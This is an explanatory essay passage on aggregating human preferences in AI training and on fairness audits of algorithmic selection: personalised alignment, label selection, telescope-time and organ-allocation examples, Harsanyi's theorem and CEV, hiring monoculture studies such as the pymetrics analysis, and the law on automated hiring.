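*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalising models down to the individual, because most people can be in the minority on at least one question even when each question has a clear majority. Suppose users split 60/40 on each of three independent matters of style. A model that follows the majority on all three suits only 22% of users completely, and 6% get the style they dislike every time.

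The practical difficulty is learning what each person wants. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) describe a method that looks for the main ways a crowd's preferences differ, without knowing who gave which answer. The method then adapts to a new user from a limited number of questions. They tested it on control tasks rather than language.

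Telling a model who it is serving may not be enough. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favour a particular group did not fully correct this. Dierking and colleagues had more success with further training, which taught their one-sided Llama model only to recognise which answer expressed which view. Its ability to follow either view on request rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default answers mostly stayed the same.

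### Whose preferences should developers ask about?

Human judgments are expensive, so developers often use AI to predict what people would choose. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and has to decide whose labels to collect.

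They score each person $i$ by how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. The score $U_i$ is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, and a real label has no error. The developer then maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

where $w_i$ is a weight, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number (0.5 in the main tests) and $\rho$ is at most 1. This is a weighted alpha-fair objective with $\rho = 1-\alpha$, so $\rho=1$ with equal weights gives the average score, and lower values favour people whom the AI represents badly. With $\rho=-5$, the same improvement counts about 1.7 times as much for someone with a score of 0.78 as for someone with 0.90.

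The method estimates the AI's errors by comparing its guesses with those of three larger models. It then repeatedly buys the label that adds most to the objective. Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels this way gives the best possible total if the estimated errors are right.

They also prove that maximising the average can leave a group far below a standard that the developer could have met. Their proof needs only two people and one label. Suppose Ann's score is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.2, and the developer can ask one of them for a real label, which would raise that person's score to 1. Asking Ann would meet the developer's standard, which is 1 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. But asking Ann gives an average of 0.6 and asking Bob gives 0.7, so a developer who maximises the average asks Bob and leaves Ann at 0.4. The example can be changed to leave Ann's score as close to zero as one likes.

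This is a slightly odd example of unfairness, because Bob was worse off than Ann, and the developer would also have asked him under a rule that put the worst-off first. The theorem establishes that the average does not account for a standard, whatever the reasons behind it. The developer can fix this by changing the weights, and will ask Ann if her weight is more than 4/3 of Bob's. More generally, when separate groups each have a minimum average score and some choice of labels meets all the minimums, there are weights for which at least one best choice also meets them. If several choices tie for best, the developer still has to pick one that meets the minimums.

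In the main tests, the developer could buy 20% of the labels. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on four collections of 67 to 77 invented characters each, and measured how well it predicted the characters' preferences. Training with the selected labels closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between a model trained only on the AI's guesses and one trained only on real labels.

Using real labels throughout, instead of guesses alone, raised the average score on new comparisons by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. In the Africa collection, the score was 83.4% with guesses alone, 84.1% with 20% of the real labels chosen at random, 84.8% with labels chosen by Ding and colleagues' method, and 85.0% with all the real labels. The "real" labels also came from a language model, because the characters were invented. The researchers did use answers from real survey respondents, but only to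 test the choice of labels.

The weights clearly affected whose labels were accurate. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the characters raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, and more than a third of the budget went to them. But after training, changing the weights and $\rho$ moved each of the model's scores by no more than 0.13 points in the two collections where the researchers checked. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the AI's mistakes, whoever they concern. Ding and colleagues also measure how well a model predicts people's preferences, which isn't the same as people's chance of getting an answer they like.

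### Agents with more than one objective

A reinforcement learning agent learns from repeated attempts at a task, called episodes. If it serves several people, each episode gives each of them a return. The designer must either score each episode and average the scores, which researchers call expected scalarised returns, or average each person's returns and score the averages, which they call scalarised expected returns. These are again the ex post objective, based on outcomes, and the ex ante objective, based on chances.

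Suppose an agent divides telescope time between two astronomers, and each episode is one night. It can give one astronomer all ten hours, or split the night, which gives each four hours because changing the equipment takes two. The designer wants to maximise the smaller share.

| Policy | Each night | Score, then average | Average, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first astronomer | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
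| Toss a coin each night | 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Split every night | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we score each night and then average, splitting is best and the coin toss is as bad as favouritism, but if we average first, the coin toss is best. *MaxMin-RLHF* averages first, so a coin toss between frank and gentle comments satisfies its objective.

The better choice depends partly on whether the same people come back. If two astronomers share the telescope all year, tossing a coin each night gives each of them about half the nights, and more hours than splitting every night would. If a different pair comes every night, each average covers many people who filled the same role, "the first astronomer" or "the second astronomer". The agent can then score 5 while half of its users get no telescope time, although each of them had an even chance of getting it.

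### Does Harsanyi's theorem settle what an AI should want?

Some people have argued that an AI's goals must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. The blog post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post replaces Harsanyi's society with the AI and makes nearly the same assumptions.

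The post concludes that the objective should not include an extra term for equality. An AI with such a term might choose something that everyone thinks is worse, as Fleurbaey's planner can. On this view, equality matters only because people dislike risk, and their own utilities already reflect that.

An early commenter replied that the right response to somebody who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is "tell me which of my premises you dislike". People who side with Diamond dislike the premise that the AI must maximise expected utility, and Epstein and Segal's alternative lets them drop it without overruling unanimous preferences.

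Another commenter gave a practical reason to want such an AI. Suppose one party wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Neither would agree to an AI that was certain to side with the other, but both would accept one that tossed a coin to choose between them, since a 50% chance is better than 30%. An AI that strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain outcome breaks the axioms of expected utility. Someone objected that this reasoning protects whatever people have now, so a kidnapper could complain of being worse off if the AI freed the victim.

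The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, and who gets nothing can depend on them. When commenters raised the problem of a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of everything than other people that maximising the sum would give it everything, the post's author answered that one could multiply its utility by a small number. That may be sensible, but the theorem can't justify the choice of number. The theorem doesn't support pooled preference training as it stands either, because the fitted reward can rank frank comments higher when an equally weighted sum of people's utilities ranks gentle ones higher.

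The commenters also considered tossing the coin first, then building an AI that maximises a fixed sum. Each party gets its 50% chance, and the finished AI obeys the axioms. One commenter found this unsatisfying because the parties have to agree on the fair lottery themselves, and the AI doesn't share their preference for it. The party that lost the toss would also have had only one chance, before the AI existed, and might have no chance in any decision the AI made afterwards.

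## Should AI objectives be audited person by person?

The developer of the story-commenting model could truthfully report that 60% of users get the comments they like without revealing that the other 40% never do. Somebody has to calculate each user's chance of getting comments they like to find that out. Hospitals and employers could calculate each patient's or job applicant's chance of being selected, usually by rerunning their own software under slightly different conditions and recording whom it selects.

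### What an audit would compute

An auditor can vary three things between runs, and each is useful for a different purpose:

- Changing the random seed, with the same people and the same weights, shows how the software breaks ties.
- Changing the pool shows whether a person misses out only because of who else happened to apply.
- Changing the weights within their likely error shows whether a mistaken estimate could have decided the result.

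Averaging all the runs into one figure would be a mistake. If a kidney patient had no chance in January's pool but good prospects over the year, the average would hide both facts.

If the pool and weights are fixed, the auditor can use a forced-inclusion test instead of sampling. The test, based on the method of Demeulemeester and colleagues, measures how far the total falls if the solution must include a particular person. The table applies it to four patients, each competing separately for an organ against a patient with a weight of 1.00. The last column assumes that doctors' estimates of both weights have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02.

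| Patient's weight | Chance with the weights fixed | Loss if the patient must get the organ | Share of re-estimates in which the patient would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Any, but not compatible | 0 | No feasible allocation | 0 |

None of the four patients has a chance, but their situations are very different. The hospital has little reason to be confident that it chose correctly between the patients at 1.00 and 0.99. It can be much more confident about the patient at 0.90, and no rule could have helped the last one.

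The 36% in the first row measures how easily an error could have caused the patient's exclusion, not a chance that the patient had.

Re-estimating the weights can also miss errors that every version of a model shares. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, simulated a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients for a care programme. They counted a patient as qualified if the patient would have enough chronic illnesses the following year. They trained many models of nearly equal accuracy in four ways, for example by resampling the training data or using different facts about the patients. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model.

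The finding shows that someone the programme was meant for can be denied a place under a thousand similar models. Other selections would have included just as many qualified people while giving these patients places. But the hospital could identify those selections only after it knew who had become ill, so it didn't necessarily pass over an obviously better choice.

### Why the auditor has to rerun the whole pool

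A model trained on past decisions to predict each person's chance can be wrong when places are limited. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) explain why in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. A standard prediction model uses data about one applicant at a time, but whether a school admits that applicant depends on everybody else who applies.

In one of their examples, a music director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. There are too few good cellists, so the director fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director can admit both the cellist and a violinist who would otherwise have missed out, and two bassists lose their places. The new application changes the results of three other people, even though nothing about them is different.

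Dong and colleagues tested predictions on data from New York City's high schools. Accuracy fell as the applicant pool became less like the one in the training data, and fell further for schools whose decisions were more sensitive to who applied. The city's tool for applicants avoids the problem by running the schools' known rules on several assumed pools. It shows students only whether their odds are low, medium or high, which is probably as much precision as the assumptions can support.

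An auditor can copy this approach if the organisation discloses its rule. If a school relies on interviews or on records that the auditor can't see, the auditor will have to guess part of the simulation.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent trials and the software never selects a certain applicant. The applicant may still have a small chance. If the true chance is $p$, the probability of no selections in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest chance that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

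$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials, this is about 1%. The auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a selection to lower it to 0.1%, and no number of trials could bring it to zero. But a single selection proves that the applicant had some chance under the simulated conditions.

The problem grows when an audit covers many people. If 10,000 applicants each have a 1% chance of selection, about 490 of them will never be selected in 300 trials. An auditor who reported those 490 as excluded would be wrong about all of them. Running another 300 trials for the 490 would leave about 24 still unselected, so it makes sense to use most of the computing time on people who were not selected in the first round.

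The trials also have to use independently drawn pools, because running one pool with 300 different seeds reveals almost nothing about other pools. Ten years of records from the UK kidney sharing scheme, for example, contain only 40 real pools. A patient whom the software would have passed over in all 40 could still have up to a 7% chance of being selected in the next one. The auditor could create more pools by drawing patients at random from past records, but would then be assuming that future patients will resemble past ones.

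Forced inclusion gives the auditor more information from each pool. If the patient would have missed out in all 40 pools, the auditor can also report that including her would have reduced the number of transplants by one in 12 pools and left it unchanged in the other 28. That result would suggest examining the program's tie-breaking before its objective.

The same statistics apply to a language model. If the story-commenting model gives gentle comments 1.7% of the time, 300 sampled answers should include about five gentle ones. If it gives them 0.02% of the time, the sample has a 94% chance of including none. Sampling answers takes little compute, but retraining the model hundreds of times to see how its behaviour depends on who supplied the preferences usually takes a lot.

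### The weights that past decisions imply

An auditor who doesn't know an organisation's weights can sometimes infer them from its choices. Suppose a planner who maximises a weighted sum gives a treatment to patient A, who gains $m_A$, instead of patient B, who would gain $m_B$. Then

$$w_A m_A \ge w_B m_B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \ge \frac{m_B}{m_A}.$$

For example, when the UK liver score ranks a 65-year-old who would gain 11 years ahead of a 30-year-old who would gain 37, it implicitly gives each year the older patient would gain at least 3.4 times the weight of each year the younger patient would gain.

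Hu and Chen show that the weights can be inferred exactly when the planner can divide the good, as with money. If an extra pound would do twice as much for one person as for another, and the planner still doesn't move money from the second person to the first, the planner must be giving the first person half the weight of the second. They suggest comparing these weights with those that economists have inferred from taxes and public policy, or from surveys of what people think is fair.

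Each choice about an all-or-nothing treatment only limits the weights to a range, but several choices together can narrow that range. If the same liver scheme preferred a 30-year-old who would gain 40 years to a 65-year-old who would gain 8, the ratio would have to be between 3.4 and 5.

The method has two weaknesses. First, any decisions will fit some set of individual weights, so an auditor has to restrict the weights, for instance by assuming that all patients in the same age band have the same weight, and then check whether any such weights fit. Second, the result depends on how the auditor measures benefit. If we count only the next five years, as the liver score does, the same choice is consistent with equal weights. So the dispute over the score is mainly about what to count, and inferring the weights can't settle it.

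### What the law asks for

Most legal standards for automated decisions concern groups. In the United States, investigators may look more closely at an employer's hiring for a job if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias using similar ratios.

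In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show how much the result of such an audit depends on which data it combines. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with short online games. Across all the applications, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test.

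When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% failed the test for black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), the co-author Sarah Bana gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so the two effects cancel out in the average. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance seems to call for auditors to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Employers can also decide for themselves whether New York's law covers them, which has weakened it in practice.

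Checking each position would be an improvement, but a position can pass the test and still exclude the same individuals every time.

Optimising for group fairness tends to produce fixed exclusions. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should lend to somebody. It proves that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between the bank's benefit and fairness to groups use fixed thresholds for each group. The bank might lend to everyone in one group with at least a 60% chance of repaying and everyone in the other with at least a 55% chance. Someone in the second group with a 54% chance would never get a loan. Under some fairness measures, the best rule instead has an upper limit, so the bank turns away the people most likely to repay and lends to less reliable people in the same group.

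Hu and Chen prove that a stricter group standard, which permits a smaller gap between two groups, can leave both with fewer favourable decisions when a classifier has no fixed number of places to fill. A person-by-person audit would at least show who was worse off.

The European Union's AI Act classifies tools for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Employers will have to monitor the tools they use. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

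The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. An employer could meet all these requirements without calculating any applicant's chance of selection. But the records the Act requires would make the calculation easier, and a developer could reasonably treat unexplained exclusions as one of the risks to manage.

### One system or all the systems a person meets?

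*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) argues for looking at all the opportunities open to a person instead of one organisation's decisions, and for dealing with severe bottlenecks first.

For $n$ people and $m$ decision-makers, the systemic exclusion rate (the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects) is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m} r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if decision-maker $j$ rejects person $i$ and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for someone with no acceptances.

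In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure to test whether employers could avoid the problem by using different language models. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés for various jobs. In their simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. With 20 firms whose rankings were independent, that share would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, it was about 20%. Using different models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than using the same one, but far more than independent rankings would have.

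Some of that 20% may be justified, because the firms were all hiring for the same job and would all have reason to reject a plainly unsuitable résumé. The sample was also small, and 20% of 60 résumés is only 12. But Kim and colleagues found that the models also shared mistakes. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors. The models in the study are now old, and if this pattern has continued, newer ones may agree even more.

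In the pymetrics records of real hiring, the models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and one in 6,000. The comparison is rough because some positions rejected more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this in their own calculation and also found significantly more such rejections than chance would produce.

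One reason is that the company kept each applicant's results from the games for 330 days. A person who applied for several jobs in that time was assessed on the same results each time, usually by different models. But 42 models served positions at more than one company, so in some cases the same model assessed the same results again. Those applicants might have thought that each company was assessing them independently.

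To see whether anyone would fail every model, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52, including some who had been rejected by every position they actually applied to. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each applicant to positions connected to their real applications, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

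Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. They found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions, and they take this as a sign that shared algorithms cause the excess. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave firms little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even human recruiters who had never met would tend to reject some of the same people.

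### Do shared algorithms leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion rests partly on a mistake about numbers. If 100 people apply for 20 jobs, 80 will go without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 20. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the next.

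Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it concerns interviews. Suppose 20 firms each have one job and interview 25 of 100 applicants, for a total of 500 interviews. If the firms share a ranking, the same 25 people get 20 interviews each. If they rank applicants independently, nearly everyone gets some interviews, five on average. Either way, 80 people end up without a job.

When Kim and colleagues simulated jobs instead of interviews, with 60 applicants and 30 places, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. The people hired got jobs they liked more, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants independently. Independent rankings therefore favour people with time to apply widely.

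Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to somebody who doesn't get the job, apart from some practice and encouragement. They also reject the idea that an applicant the software screens out never had a chance. They say that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. This comparison works for an applicant who could have prepared better, but it is less convincing for someone whose score depends on a trait they can't change or on a mistake in their records.

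Their next target is the argument that separate algorithms give more people a chance of a job, even if the same number get one. They make three replies:

- A shared algorithm can include a random step, and separate algorithms can all be fixed. If the order in which firms hire is also fixed, separate algorithms give every applicant a chance of either 0 or 1 as well.
- Job applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified. Broome thinks that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance, but Hedden and Raghavan object that he offers no argument for this beyond finding the alternative implausible.
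- Even if Broome is right, spreading the chances out may not bring them closer to what fairness requires. If two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

The first reply is correct, so an auditor can't infer anyone's chance from the number of algorithms in use. The second shifts the burden of proof, but it gives no reason to think that a tiny difference in merit should decide everything.

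The third reply depends on the numbers. If the fair chances were 51% and 49%, a coin toss would be far closer to them than a certain choice would. It also depends on how we measure closeness. Adding up the differences treats a fall from 10% to zero the same as a fall from 60% to 50%. Someone who thinks having no chance is a special kind of wrong would use a different measure, such as the Nash product, which gives the worst possible score if anyone's chance is zero.

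Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people out of work year after year. They answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms can be surprisingly rigid. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they still hire A and C between them, and B is out of work again. The example shows that separate algorithms don't guarantee turnover, but we would need data to know how often either system leaves the same people out.

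Kathleen Creel, the philosopher who has done most to develop the exclusion objection, makes a different argument in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarise. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement if an alternative with little downside would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery reduced systemic exclusion with a small loss of utility, which suggests that such an alternative may exist.

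Creel is also an author of the pymetrics study, which appeared a month after Hedden and Raghavan's paper. The study doesn't discuss their critique, but it does help with one possible doubt, whether the effect occurs in real hiring. Creel says it was the first time the team could show the effect in real hiring data. The study can't settle the point about numbers, because the records don't include who was eventually hired and nothing in them suggests that the firms would have created more jobs with different software.

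Creel's argument works best for human attention, because a firm can read a few more applications without having more jobs to offer. Hedden and Raghavan seem to be right that the number of jobs doesn't change, but it can still matter who gets them. If a shared algorithm badly underrates a good candidate, every firm repeats the error, while a firm with separate software might notice the candidate. If that firm hires the candidate, somebody else misses out, but perhaps someone with a weaker claim to the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this argument, agreeing that firms using several independent algorithms can hire better people than firms sharing one equally accurate algorithm. They add that firms might do as well by combining the algorithms into one, if that proved practical.

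### Is it worth auditing each person?

The best practical reason for an audit is that some exclusions are errors that totals don't reveal, such as the UK liver score's low ranking of patients with cancer. Forced inclusion takes little extra work because it reuses software the organisation already has. It also needs no information about race or sex, which is an advantage over group audits because about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

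However, giving someone no chance is often justified. A hospital should never hire a surgeon who has no medical training, and people would soon ignore an audit that counted this as a failure. A more useful audit would flag people whose inclusion would lower the total by less than the likely error in that total. In the organ example, it would flag the patient at 0.99 but not the one at 0.90. The hospital would then have to explain the exclusion, correct it or hold a lottery.

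A rule that only banned zero chances would also be easy to evade. An employer could pass by giving every rejected applicant a one-in-a-million chance. It could also choose a period long enough to make small chances look acceptable, since a 2% chance in each run becomes about 55% over 40 runs. An audit standard would therefore need to specify a minimum chance, the period it covers and the facts to hold fixed. These choices will be partly arbitrary, as the four-fifths rule is, but a shared standard lets people compare results.

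Privacy is a bigger obstacle for audits that cover several organisations. A hospital can audit how it treats its own patients without sharing any data, but measuring systemic exclusion requires linking the same person's applications to different employers. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because the vendor gave each applicant a single identifier. The data that American employers send to the government each year are anonymous totals, which can't be linked. Regulators could instead ask vendors for their records, which would avoid building a new database of everybody's rejections but would miss people whom several unrelated vendors reject.

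Detailed results could also help people cheat. If an applicant learns that one more year of claimed experience would have got them an interview, they may be tempted to claim it. Hedden and Raghavan note that this kind of gaming can bring greater benefits when every firm uses the same test, though people can also game a single firm's test. An auditor could reduce the risk by giving the full results only to the organisation and a regulator, and telling individuals whether the system had made a mistake about them. But people who are told less are less able to challenge a decision, so how much they are told should depend on how easily the organisation can check their claims.

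Someone who thinks only outcomes matter won't object to a zero chance in itself. On that view, the patient at 0.99 has no complaint if the other patient would have benefited more. But even someone who holds this view should want to know whether the estimates were right, and an organisation can't learn much about people it always turns away. A forced-inclusion test uses the organisation's own weights, so it can't show whether those weights are wrong.

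It would help with this if employers followed Bana's suggestion to regularly let a random group of applicants through the first stage of screening, whatever their scores, and see how they do. The average position in the pymetrics data had 2,404 applications, of which the models would reject about 1,000. Letting through a random 2% of those would give recruiters about 20 more applications to read. Each rejected applicant would have a one-in-fifty chance of being seen by a recruiter, and over many positions the employer would find out how often its software had been wrong.
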